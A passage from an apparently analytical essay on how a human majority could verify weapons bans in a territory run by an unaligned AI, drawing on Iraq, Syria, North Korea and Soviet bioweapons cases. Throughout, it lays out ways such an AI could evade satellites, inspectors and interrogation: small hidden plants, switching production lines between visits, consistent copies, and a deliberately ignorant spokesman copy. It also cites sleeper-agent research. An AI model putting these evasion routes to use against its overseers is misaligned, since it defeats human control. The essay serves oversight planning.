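Enrichment plants have also shrunk. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison between the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which covered 44 acres and employed some 12,000 people, and a centrifuge plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. The smaller plant would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million in 2014. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp concluded that governments might have to focus on why states want nuclear weapons instead of relying on control of technology. With an unaligned AI, governments would then have to rely on a judgement about its motives, which are what outsiders understand least.

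One alternative is to look for the steps before enrichment. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested looking for the plants that turn uranium into centrifuge feed, because they might release more detectable dust than the centrifuges. *Eyes on U* (2019) reports that satellite images helped find unconfirmed uranium mines and mills. However, a literature review by the National Institute of Advanced Studies in India (2015) found that uranium mines have no unique signature from above. An enclave with a hidden stock of uranium could skip both steps.

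Better instruments are another possibility. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp imagined cheap, solar-powered boxes that would sample the air for uranyl fluoride. Weather records could then narrow the source to a few buildings, which inspectors could ask to visit. He acknowledged that the detectors would have to be extraordinarily sensitive. They would also have to be close to the source. If each had a range of 3 km, covering an enclave about the size of Belgium would take roughly 1,300, nearly all of them inside the border. In *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Glaser, Walker and Patton (2016) were more hopeful about commercial satellites and a technique for counting individual atoms of rare gases, but they agreed that centrifuge plants have weak signatures.

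The discoveries in North Korea do not refute Kemp, because they do not show that analysts could find a cafeteria-sized plant somewhere in an industrial territory. North Korea's programme is large. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by VERTIC, a British verification group, that the country can now make about 375 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, more than 13 times the IAEA's significant quantity. Analysts also knew roughly what to look for and had been watching Yongbyon for decades.

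Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, thought that research could improve detection but that simple countermeasures would make it an unreliable basis for long-term agreements. The snow-free roof at Kangson doesn't refute him. Heat can show that a known building is in use, but bakeries and data centres also melt snow. Kemp seems to be right about small plants, and one small plant would be enough for an AI-controlled territory.

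### What the enclave can't avoid

Nearly all the energy that computers and machines use becomes heat, and even a very intelligent AI would have to get rid of it. A 1 GW data centre cooled by evaporation would turn about 36,000 tonnes of water into vapour every day. The enclave could cool it with fans or river water instead, but couldn't run it for long without releasing a large flow of warm air or water.

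Smaller heat sources are much harder to detect. A reactor giving off 25 MW of heat, about as much as the older one at Yongbyon, would warm a river carrying 500 cubic metres a second by only about 0.01°C once the water had mixed. A satellite might see a warm plume near the outlet, but sensors downstream would not detect the change. Rock can absorb the heat from an installation deep underground. One using 1 MW for a year would warm a block of rock 113 m on each side by 10°C, and heat takes decades to travel through 100 m of rock. At 1 GW, a year's heat would warm a block more than a kilometre on each side by the same amount.

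Digging an underground hall 100 m long, 25 m wide and 10 m high produces about 65,000 tonnes of broken rock, or 3,250 loads for a 20-tonne lorry. Satellites passing once a day would almost certainly photograph some of the lorries or the growing heap. But they could miss a laboratory in an existing basement, which needs no digging, and a pathogen or computer program, which weighs practically nothing.

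Satellites can miss even large movements if they take images too rarely. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) estimated that the plant would have needed 300 to 400 transfers of gas cylinders after 2012 if it ran at full capacity. Analysts saw none. The plant may have run well below capacity, but analysts could also have missed the transfers. If each transfer was visible for two hours and analysts received one image a month, they had about a 43% chance of missing all of 300.

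Under these limits, as with the power accounts, the majority could detect a large reactor or a drone factory that ships thousands of units, but not a single small workshop. It can therefore be much more confident that there is no arms build-up than that there are no weapons at all.

### Software and access to images

Photographing an enclave the size of Belgium once at 30 cm per pixel produces about 340 billion pixels. Thirty passes a day produce about 10 trillion, far too many for people to examine. Software already counts vehicles and ships and flags new buildings, and satellite companies sell these services alongside their pictures. Defense One (2021) reported an early example in which researchers used vehicle activity and other signs to judge that Iran had mostly completed a new centrifuge hall. They guessed that assembly might start in 18 months to two years.

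Software is better at detecting a change than at explaining it. Few centrifuge plants are known, so a program would have few examples to learn from, and it would have none of a new kind of weapons factory. In the North Korean cases, published accounts describe people measuring halls and comparing photographs. Software could search a whole territory for buildings that need this kind of study, but a busy industrial enclave would have thousands of large sheds, most of them unrelated to weapons.

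Satellite images are now widely available. The American company Planet photographs nearly all the Earth's land every day at a resolution of 3 to 4 metres, and several other companies sell sharper images on request. Sam Lair, a think tank researcher, was the first to identify the 2026 extension at Yongbyon. Independent researchers can therefore check a government's accusations, at least while companies are free to sell to them. In March 2025 the United States temporarily stopped giving Ukraine access to commercial images, and a majority could similarly restrict images that undermined its case. The enclave could also buy images of the majority's bases unless sellers refused.

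### Looking beyond the border

An AI that expected its territory to be watched might put a weapons workshop outside it. The Earth's surface is about 17,000 times the area of Belgium. A hidden site would need energy and material, but it could in principle run on sunlight in a desert, fuel aboard a ship or rented electricity in a city. About 2.5 hectares of solar panels could supply an average of 1 MW. The sea is especially hard to search because radar can't penetrate salt water and light fades within a couple of hundred metres even in clear water. If the AI could launch rockets, the majority would also have to watch orbit, and eventually the Moon and asteroids.

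Outside the enclave, the majority can meter its own power grids, inspect its own ports and search a suspicious warehouse without negotiating. Satellites can follow ships and lorries that leave the enclave and detect the heat from rocket launches. These checks would work best against an AI that had to send equipment across the border. If the AI could send instructions to copies of itself or to people working for it, nothing large would have to cross, and the majority would be looking for an ordinary building in its own territory that it had no particular reason to suspect.

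## Inspection on the ground

A satellite can show a factory's roof, but somebody usually has to go inside to learn what the factory makes. Siegfried Hecker learned in one visit to Yongbyon what satellite analysts had missed, but his hosts chose what he saw. Inspectors need a right of entry, and its scope depends on the kind of inspection.

### Four kinds of inspection

The IAEA's agreements provide for the first three kinds in the table. The fourth comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

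| Inspection | Who starts it | What inspectors may see | If the host refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | The inspectorate, on a regular schedule | Declared material, at agreed points in declared plants | The IAEA's board can find a breach and report the state to the UN Security Council |
| Short-notice | The inspectorate, at times it picks at random | Declared plants, before the host can rearrange them | As for routine visits |
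| Special | The inspectorate, when a state's information doesn't satisfy it | Further information or places, if the state agrees | The board can call access urgent and essential, then go to the Security Council |
| Challenge | Another member government | Any place in the country, declared or not, under managed access | The host has no right to refuse, but only other governments can punish it |

The IAEA normally gives a week's notice of a routine inspection, or 24 hours at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%. At some centrifuge plants, the operator must open the hall within two hours of an unannounced request, a limit meant to leave too little time to undo any forbidden changes to the pipework.

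The host of a challenge inspection can have five days' warning before inspectors enter the site. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before they land, and can then keep them out for up to 108 hours while the two sides argue about the site's boundary and what the inspectors may see. The inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site for most of that time, so the host would struggle to remove a reactor, but it could erase computer files in seconds.

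The IAEA has demanded a special inspection against a government's wishes only once. In 1992, North Korea told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to examine two places where it suspected North Korea was keeping waste from the separation. North Korea called them military sites and refused, and in March it announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council on 1 April. The agency never got access to the two sites, and in 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear weapon.

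In North Korea, samples exposed a false declaration, but nobody could then make the country admit inspectors. An agreement with an enclave could set the penalty for refusal in advance, for instance by stopping chip deliveries after 48 hours without access, so that the majority would not have to debate whether a refusal proved guilt. The enclave might reject such a clause because the majority could abuse it by demanding to see the sites whose exposure would most help an attack.

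### How many sites to visit

Suppose the enclave declares 1,000 sites, five of them in violation, and inspectors visit 100 chosen at random. The IAEA's sampling formula, rearranged, gives the chance of reaching at least one of the five:

p = 1 − (1 − n/N)^D

Suppose five of 1,000 declared sites are in violation and inspectors visit 100 sites chosen at random. Each violating site has a 90% chance of not being visited, so the inspectors miss all five with a probability of about 0.9⁵, or 59%, and reach at least one 41% of the time. They would need about 543 visits for a 98% chance of reaching at least one.

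Inspectors could also return every year. If they drew 100 new sites each time and the violations stayed where they were, the chance of detection would reach 93% after five years. For a weapons programme that needed only two years, the chance would be 65%.

All of these figures assume that the violating sites are on the list and that inspectors recognise a violation when they see it. If inspectors recognise only half of the violations they reach, the 41% falls to 23%, and if they recognise a tenth, it falls to 5%.

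Information from outside can greatly improve the odds. If satellites and power meters narrowed the locations of the five violations down to 200 suspicious sites, visiting 100 of those sites would reach at least one violation 97% of the time. But an AI that knew what made a site look suspicious would put its weapons work in the other 800 sites.

### Why both sides choose at random

Mathematicians study this contest as an *inspection game*, a kind of model that grew out of arms-control problems in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) starts from the fact that inspectors can't check everything and that the party they are checking can plan around them.

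Suppose inspectors can visit one of two sites each month. They would recognise a violation 90% of the time at site A but only 45% of the time at site B, where the machines are less familiar. If they always went to A, the AI would use B. Their best policy is to choose at random each month, with a two-thirds chance of going to B. A violation then has a 30% chance of detection at either site, and any other split would make one site safer for the AI. The AI also has to randomise, because the inspectors could predict a fixed choice, and it does best by using B two-thirds of the time.

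When the AI can also choose to comply, an inspectorate can gain by announcing its policy. Suppose the AI gains 1 from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses 4 if it is caught. It will comply if the chance of a visit in any month is above 20%. The inspectorate loses 1 for each visit, 10 for each violation it catches and 50 for each one it misses.

If the inspectorate decides each month in private whether to visit, the two sides can't settle on full compliance. An inspectorate that expected no violations would save money by not visiting, and the enclave, knowing this, would cheat. The result is visits in 20% of months and violations in 2.5%, with an average loss to the inspectorate of 1.25 a month. But if the inspectorate publicly binds itself to visiting in slightly more than 20% of months, the enclave does better by complying, so the violations stop and the average loss falls to about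 0.2.

Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same effect when the game lasts for many periods and the number of inspections is limited. The inspected party behaves legally for as long as inspections remain. Treaties often set such a limit. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year each, so a country that had received its eighteenth in October would know that no more were coming until the next treaty year. An agreement with an enclave should leave the total uncertain, perhaps by drawing lots every day to decide whether to inspect.

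The inspectorate publishes the probability of an inspection and picks the dates at random. This should suit a majority whose rival is probably better at spying, because there is no secret plan to steal. The inspectorate would have to make each draw at the last moment, using physical dice rather than a computer the AI might have broken into.

Commitment has drawbacks too. Leshem's *Commitment versus Flexibility* examines games in which the offender moves first and the enforcer reacts to an offence it can already see. An enclave could move first by openly starting work on a forbidden plant and daring the majority to respond, which would make the odds of a random visit irrelevant. *Inspector Leadership*, a 2009 chapter on the same mathematics, questions models in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Both sides want to avoid false alarms, so an enclave that was keeping its promises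 would have some reason to help inspectors get their measurements right.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Neither assumption behind the 41% held in Iraq. Its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, were open to the IAEA. Israel bombed one of them, the French-built Osirak reactor, in June 1981. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on records that American-led forces captured from Saddam Hussein's government in 2003, the attack led Iraq to pursue its weapons programme in secret. Saddam told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies.

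Iraq tried several ways of enriching uranium and got furthest with electromagnetic separation, in which magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land in a different place. The United States had used this method for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned it as inefficient, so few people were looking for it. Iraq first separated uranium this way in January 1986.

IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha about twice a year while this was going on. They checked the declared reactor fuel and found it all there, but didn't enter the other buildings, some of which housed enrichment research. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later ran the IAEA, described it as "a beat cop with a blindfold". National intelligence agencies did little better. Israel first heard of the secret enrichment in 1989, and the size of the programme surprised the United States even after the Gulf War.

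After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. The plan was to use highly enriched fuel between visits by the inspectors who had been checking it. American bombing in early 1991 ended the work. The IAEA estimates that converting such fuel takes weeks or at most a few months, so inspections twice a year could have come too late.

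### What they found after the war

The ceasefire required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and trade sanctions were to last until it did. The IAEA took on the nuclear work, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, took on the rest. Their inspectors could go anywhere without permission and had foreign intelligence to guide them.

In June 1991, Iraqi guards kept a nuclear inspection team out of a barracks near Baghdad for three days. By the time they let the inspectors in, the suspicious equipment had gone. Five days after first asking for access, the team found the equipment at another site, on lorries driving away. The inspectors took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Within about ten days, Iraq admitted to electromagnetic separation.

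The inspectors found no bomb, but in September a team seized files from offices in Baghdad that proved Iraq had been designing one. When the team refused to give the files back, Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days. The files linked the weapon design to a complex at Al Atheer. Inspectors had already seen the complex, which Iraq had described as a centre for materials research, but they needed the files to understand what it was for.

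That spring, Kamil had told the scientist writing Iraq's nuclear disclosure to include only what outsiders already knew. Saddam also ordered his officials to secretly destroy the forbidden weapons and the evidence that they had existed. Iraq thus did much of what the UN had demanded, but in a way that the inspectors could not confirm.

In August 1995 Kamil defected to Jordan. Iraq's leaders didn't know how much he would reveal, so they disclosed a great deal themselves. They took inspectors to his farm, where crates held more than half a million pages of weapons documents, and claimed that he had hidden them. Iraq also admitted to the crash programme of 1990 and to a far larger biological programme than it had acknowledged. Iraq's fear of what Kamil might say probably led to more disclosures than his testimony did.

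By 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make material for a nuclear weapon, but UNSCOM still had unanswered questions about chemical and biological weapons. Iraq stopped cooperating that year, and the inspectors left in December, just before American and British bombing. They did not return until late 2002, a few months before the United States invaded over weapons that Iraq no longer had.

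People draw different lessons from the later years. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that Iraq held back because its leaders came to believe that nothing they admitted would end the sanctions. In August 1991 Saddam complained to his advisers that he had given up everything and received "not even a piece of bread". Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, emphasize force more, finding that governments tend to cheat on terms they were forced to accept and that a military threat may be the best way to secure compliance. However, they think the 1998 bombing backfired.

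The recordings support the first account, at least for the years before 1998, when Saddam's circle was still discussing how to get the sanctions lifted. The two accounts are compatible, because a threat works only if the other side believes that complying will remove it. An enclave found cheating would also have to judge whether complying would remove the threat. The majority could encourage confession by promising a lower penalty for violations the AI reported itself, and by keeping that promise the first time the AI reported one.

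### The Additional Protocol

Governments concluded from the cases of Iraq and North Korea that the IAEA needed to look beyond declared material. In May 1997 the agency's board approved a model for the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's inspection agreement. More than 140 states have brought one into force. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021.

Under the protocol, a state also declares uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, and research on producing nuclear material, even if the research uses none. It describes every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. They can take *environmental samples*, usually by wiping surfaces with cloths and testing the dust for traces of uranium or plutonium.

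These rules would have made Iraq's research at Tuwaitha much harder to hide, because inspectors could have taken swipe samples in the building next to the reactor. They would have helped less with the main separation plant at Tarmiya, which was at a different site. The agency may ask for access to places a state hasn't declared, but it first needs a reason to choose them. A majority could demand the same rights in an enclave and would have the same difficulty with a site it didn't know about.

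### Challenge inspections and Syria

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention were meant to solve this problem. Any member government that suspects another of breaking the convention can name a site and have inspectors sent there, and the OPCW's governing council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No government is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

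A government that demands a challenge inspection has to reveal some of what it knows, may face a demand in return, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The host would have had five days to clear up, so finding an empty building would prove very little. The longer the right went unused, the more serious an accusation the first request would seem. A majority that wanted to keep the right usable might have to request inspections regularly, even without much suspicion, so that a visit did not imply guilt.

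In Syria the inspectors had even stronger rights, and the government deceived them for over a decade. Syria joined the convention in 2013 after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people at Ghouta, near Damascus. The Security Council gave inspectors the right to visit any site. Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports that Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. An international operation destroyed them all, and the OPCW also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

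Syria's declaration was incomplete. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 problems that inspectors had found in it since 2014, of which seven had been resolved by May 2026. Several of the unresolved problems concerned large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might have kept. Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. In 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to correct its declaration, but Syria took none of the required steps. The member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this did not change its behaviour.

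Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. They had 26 declared locations to check and information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 they had visited over 20 locations, at least four of which appeared to be sites that should have been declared. War in the region forced the team out in March 2026, and 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. At the pace of the first 14 months, visiting all the locations would take about seven years.

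The main discovery came that May, when searches at three locations turned up more than 70 rockets and bombs and ingredients for sarin, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. In June Syria added a production facility, two stores and the munitions to its declaration, and it regained its rights in July.

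In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. They were evidently empty, since Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that the team had come to deal with unfilled munitions. As late as early November, inspectors identified what they believe is equipment for producing or using chemical weapons, according to Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026).

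In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told Flatoff (2026) that he doubted a completely accurate declaration was possible. Russia disputes the OPCW's findings. In UN News' *Syria*, its delegate complains that the OPCW was too quick to assign blame and had "long ago compromised itself".

For ten years, inspectors could tell that Assad's declaration was false but couldn't find what it left out. They made the breakthrough after a new government gave them access, let them interview former weapons scientists and eventually provided more than 100,000 documents. Inspectors in South Africa also depended on a government that wanted to be believed. A majority can't count on a change of regime in a territory run by a single AI.

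### Inspecting a plant run by AI

No inspector has yet had to check compliance with a weapons ban in a plant that an unaligned AI designed and runs, but inspections of human-run plants suggest what would be difficult.

The first problem is working out what the machines do. Inspectors recognise a nerve-agent plant partly by its safety measures for workers, such as heavy ventilation and stocks of antidotes. A plant with no workers might have none of these. Inspectors also rely on the lists of equipment in the Additional Protocol and of chemicals in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a new invention would be on neither list. They could ask the AI to explain a strange machine, then test the explanation by feeding in known materials and analysing what came out. This would show what the machine did that day, but not what else it could do.

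The agreement could instead allow only machines of approved designs, so that any unfamiliar machine would be a violation whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then need to recognise permitted equipment, which is much easier than recognising every possible weapon factory. This would severely restrict the enclave, because it could not improve its factories without the majority's consent.

Production lines that change between visits are a harder problem. Many chemical plants already switch products, and a factory of general-purpose robots might switch by loading new software. Suppose a line does forbidden work on three days in every 30. A visit without notice has a 10% chance of falling on one of those days, and with 12 such visits a year at random times, the chance that at least one does is 72%. The two-hour notice rule works for centrifuge halls because moving pipes takes longer than that.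 But if inspectors must give the same notice here and the line can change back in one hour, the chance is zero however often they visit.

Resident inspectors or permanent cameras would remove the warning time. Samples can also reveal past work, as they did in North Korea, but only if the work leaves distinctive traces. Uranium work does, but a milling machine leaves much the same shavings whatever it makes.

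The files from Baghdad were valuable because Iraqi officials had written them for each other, to report progress and win approval from above. *Sanctions with Inspectors* describes how Iraq's divided bureaucracy struggled to cooperate because underlings feared that a disclosure would anger Saddam even when he had authorised it. An AI running the whole enclave would not have this problem and could hand over a complete account in a day if it decided to comply. If it decided to cheat, it might never write down anything that inspectors could use.

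Avenhaus and colleagues assume that the inspected party may misreport any figure to its advantage, so the inspector measures a sample independently. Sealing the records in advance, as the enclave might already have to do for its material accounts, would stop the AI from adjusting them to suit each visit.

Inspectors can check records of a tank or a pile of metal by remeasuring it, but they have nothing to compare with a log of a robot's past actions. To check the log, the majority would have needed its own recorder on the robot at the time.

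## Informants, and what could replace them where no humans work

Governments have found many secret weapons programmes through informants, such as a scientist who defected, a doctor who heard about strange deaths or a smuggler who changed sides. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a good test of how much informants contribute, because other governments had nearly two decades to expose it with satellites and intercepted messages before anyone senior talked.

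### Biopreparat

In 1971 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a new generation of biological weapons. The next year it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them, and in 1973 it founded Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation whose plants also made medicines and veterinary products. Smithson estimates in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that the whole programme had 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 staff. Roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the defence ministry, and 10,000 on diseases of crops and livestock. Iraq's biological programme, by comparison, employed about 500 people.

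Smithson has interviewed more than 100 of the Soviet scientists. Most of them took what looked like ordinary research jobs. At the second of four levels of secrecy, they were told that their work would help defend the country against American germ weapons. They learned that it was for attack only at the third level, and heard about particular weapons only at the fourth. The KGB spied on them constantly, and very few could travel abroad. Many objected to the work but were afraid to leave, and they had no free press to turn to.

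A large workforce doesn't guarantee an early leak. Biopreparat's first senior defector left in October 1989, 16 years after its founding. If the workforce had been at full size throughout, that would be about one senior defector for every million person-years of work. At that rate, a programme the size of Iraq's would produce one every 2,000 years. But Hussein Kamil, who ran Iraq's weapons programmes, defected 12 years after the biological work restarted, so the rate depends on much more than the number of staff.

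### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, workers at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, failed to replace a ventilation filter, and about 100 grams of dried anthrax escaped. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Deaths Tied to Soviet Lab* (1994) reported 68 deaths. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

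Meselson, in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, traces the first accurate published report of the outbreak to January 1980, when a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt printed an anonymous account. American intelligence also had four Soviet informants. The most important was a physician who had talked to doctors treating the victims, and whose description of the symptoms didn't fit anthrax from infected meat. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and, according to the National Security Archive, found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military site and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. They had held this evidence for months but didn't examine it properly until human sources prompted them to.

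The informants were sometimes wrong. Early accounts described an explosion, and in 1986 the American Defense Intelligence Agency still believed that an explosion had released 10 kg of anthrax, about 100 times the later estimate. Their evidence also left officials in disagreement. The State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* shows that in March 1980 an intelligence committee saw a "high probability" of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department dissented, accepting that the accident involved weapons stocks but not that the site was still producing them.

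Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, also doubted the American account at first. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team that interviewed survivors and victims' relatives and mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military site to the city's southern edge, parallel to the wind just before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and these findings together settled the cause 15 years after the accident.

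### What the defectors added

By the late 1980s, American analysts had linked at least seven military sites to the programme and suspected that Soviet scientists were genetically engineering germs, but the CIA's head of arms control thought these estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility". In PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, the former British intelligence officer recalls that his colleagues knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked details about the weapons.

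Many of those details came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad before defecting to Britain in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists says he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. He also disclosed that part of it was for attacking cities with plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person. The British and Americans had assumed that a country with nuclear weapons wouldn't bother with biological ones. Satellite images could hardly have corrected that mistake, because it concerned what Soviet leaders wanted.

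The two governments protested in April 1990. Soviet leaders agreed to let them visit some sites, but had the sites cleaned first, and staff memorised cover stories. Davis was on the team that visited four of them in January 1991. At one he found a steel test chamber with a badly dented door, which he took as evidence of tests with explosives, though his hosts said workmen had hit it with a hammer.

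Even Pasechnik knew only part of the story. The Spectator (1993) reported that nobody had told him directly why his institute existed, and that he learned it was breaking a treaty only after he defected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, knew far more, and after defecting to the United States in 1992 he described the engineered germs, the production plans and the targets. One American scientist dismissed part of his account as "sheer fantasy". The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much the Soviet Union could produce, but Western visitors later found enormous capacity at plants such as Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which had ten four-storey fermenters.

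Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that nearly everything outsiders know about the programme came from Biopreparat's scientists and administrators. The officers who ran the military side have only ever denied the programme's existence, so outsiders know most about the parts whose staff talked.

Iraq is the main counterexample. Smithson credits UN inspectors, not defectors, with exposing its biological programme. But those inspectors could go anywhere in a defeated country, and an enclave would be unlikely to grant inspectors the same right.

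### Natanz, the Khan network and Curveball

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003 and found centrifuges. American intelligence may already have known about the site, and people still dispute where the exiles got their information. Their announcement mattered mainly because it made the site public and pressured Iran to admit inspectors.

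The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network of companies and middlemen. American and British intelligence penetrated the network, reportedly with the help of an engineer who worked for it. In October 2003 they arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its weapons programme two months later.

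Informants can also be wrong or lie. In 2002 American intelligence stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme. The claim that it had mobile germ factories rested on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell emphasised these factories when he made the case for war at the United Nations, but investigators found no credible evidence of them after the invasion. American officials had doubted Alibek, who was mostly right, and believed Curveball. Informants are probably most useful for telling inspectors where to look, since inspectors can then check the claim.

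### Protecting and paying informants

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes three ways of using people to check an agreement between states: whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. It lists 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Gemini, so a large AI project has hundreds of people who might report a violation.

A government hiding a violation could watch its staff and block their messages, so the proposal would require governments to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby building secured by the verifier. All visits would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Employees would read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. The verifier could offer asylum or money, and could discourage false reports by paying only for claims it had confirmed. The American financial regulator already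 offers similar rewards, paying whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips lead to.

Interviewers would ask many employees the same agreed questions and look for contradictions. Intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept messages without the other side's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. All three methods need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal and closely watched group, and Biopreparat's record suggests that this is a serious weakness.

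In November 2026 The National reported that the United States had also publicly offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear facilities, equipment and personnel, including the whereabouts of scientists. Iran's foreign minister asked the IAEA and the United Nations to condemn the offer. The results of such a reward are hard to judge, because it can succeed without the public hearing about it. Knowing where a scientist lives also helps anyone who wants to kill him, and Israel had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025.

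### Why an enclave might have no informants

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers how a few people could use AI to seize a state. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse an order or leak information. Advanced AI could develop weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow", and a whole workforce could be derived from a few systems. The paper is about human plotters, but its argument applies more strongly to an enclave where the ruler is also an AI.

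Copies of one AI system may also make the same decisions. If each of 1,000 human workers has an independent 0.1% chance of reporting a weapons programme in a given year, the chance that at least one reports it is 63%. If 1,000 copies of an AI each have the same 0.1% chance but always decide alike, the chance that any of them reports it is still 0.1%.

The enclave would also lack people who reveal secrets by accident. Zilinskas describes how Biopreparat scientists learned military secrets from officers they worked and socialised with. An AI can give each copy only the information it needs, and copies don't have to socialise. A territory without people would have no doctors to compare their patients' cases, as doctors in Sverdlovsk did.

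But some enclaves would have people in them. An AI that took over an existing state would at first rule millions of people, many of whom might talk if they could get a message out. The AI's own systems might also come to disagree, because copies with different tasks and further training could develop different aims. The AI might also struggle to give its successors its own aims, just as humans had struggled to give it theirs. Nobody knows how often such disagreements would arise, so a majority shouldn't count on them.

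### Suppliers and neighbours

Anyone outside the enclave who sells to it is a potential informant whom the majority can protect, pay or compel to give evidence. This works only if the enclave needs something distinctive and the seller can tell what it is for. The Khan case shows that a supplier can expose a customer's whole programme. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a possible future case in which a party hiding a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary experience, and the company's staff could report the job.

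Iraq's suppliers were much less useful. In 1988 a British company sold Iraq's health ministry about 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, and an American culture collection supplied anthrax strains. Smithson notes that Western intelligence still failed to identify Al Hakam, the factory built to produce biological weapons, before the 1991 war. The majority could do better by requiring companies to report every sale to one office, where medical supplies going to a territory with no patients would stand out.

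This source would disappear as the enclave became self-sufficient. When Iraq had trouble importing growth medium in 1990, it learned to make its own from cheap local ingredients. The Soviet programme relied mainly on domestic supplies from the start.

People living near the border could also provide evidence. If a germ escaped and infected them or their animals, investigators could compare the cases with wind records, as Meselson's team did, and do it much faster in territory the majority controlled. But this evidence would appear only after an accident, and with a contagious disease the warning might come too late.

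### Questioning the AI

Interviews expose lies because the people interviewed have to remember the same false story. When Davis's group asked about smallpox at a virus institute in Siberia in 1991, their hosts kept them waiting for about an hour, apparently while telephoning for instructions. Copies of an AI could agree on an answer almost instantly and wouldn't forget it.

Interviewers would have some advantages when questioning an AI. If the enclave handed over a copy, they could isolate it, ask the same question in thousands of ways and erase its memory after each attempt. This works only if the copy knows about the weapons and can't hide its knowledge consistently, so the enclave could defeat it by handing over a copy that it had kept ignorant. Pasechnik ran an institute for years without knowing that its work broke a treaty, and an AI spokesman in the same position could pass a perfect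 lie detector.

The experimental evidence isn't encouraging either. Forethought notes that researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them. In a 2025 experiment, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only question the model from outside, failed. An AI capable of ruling a territory would presumably be much harder to question than these models.

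### Paying AI systems to report

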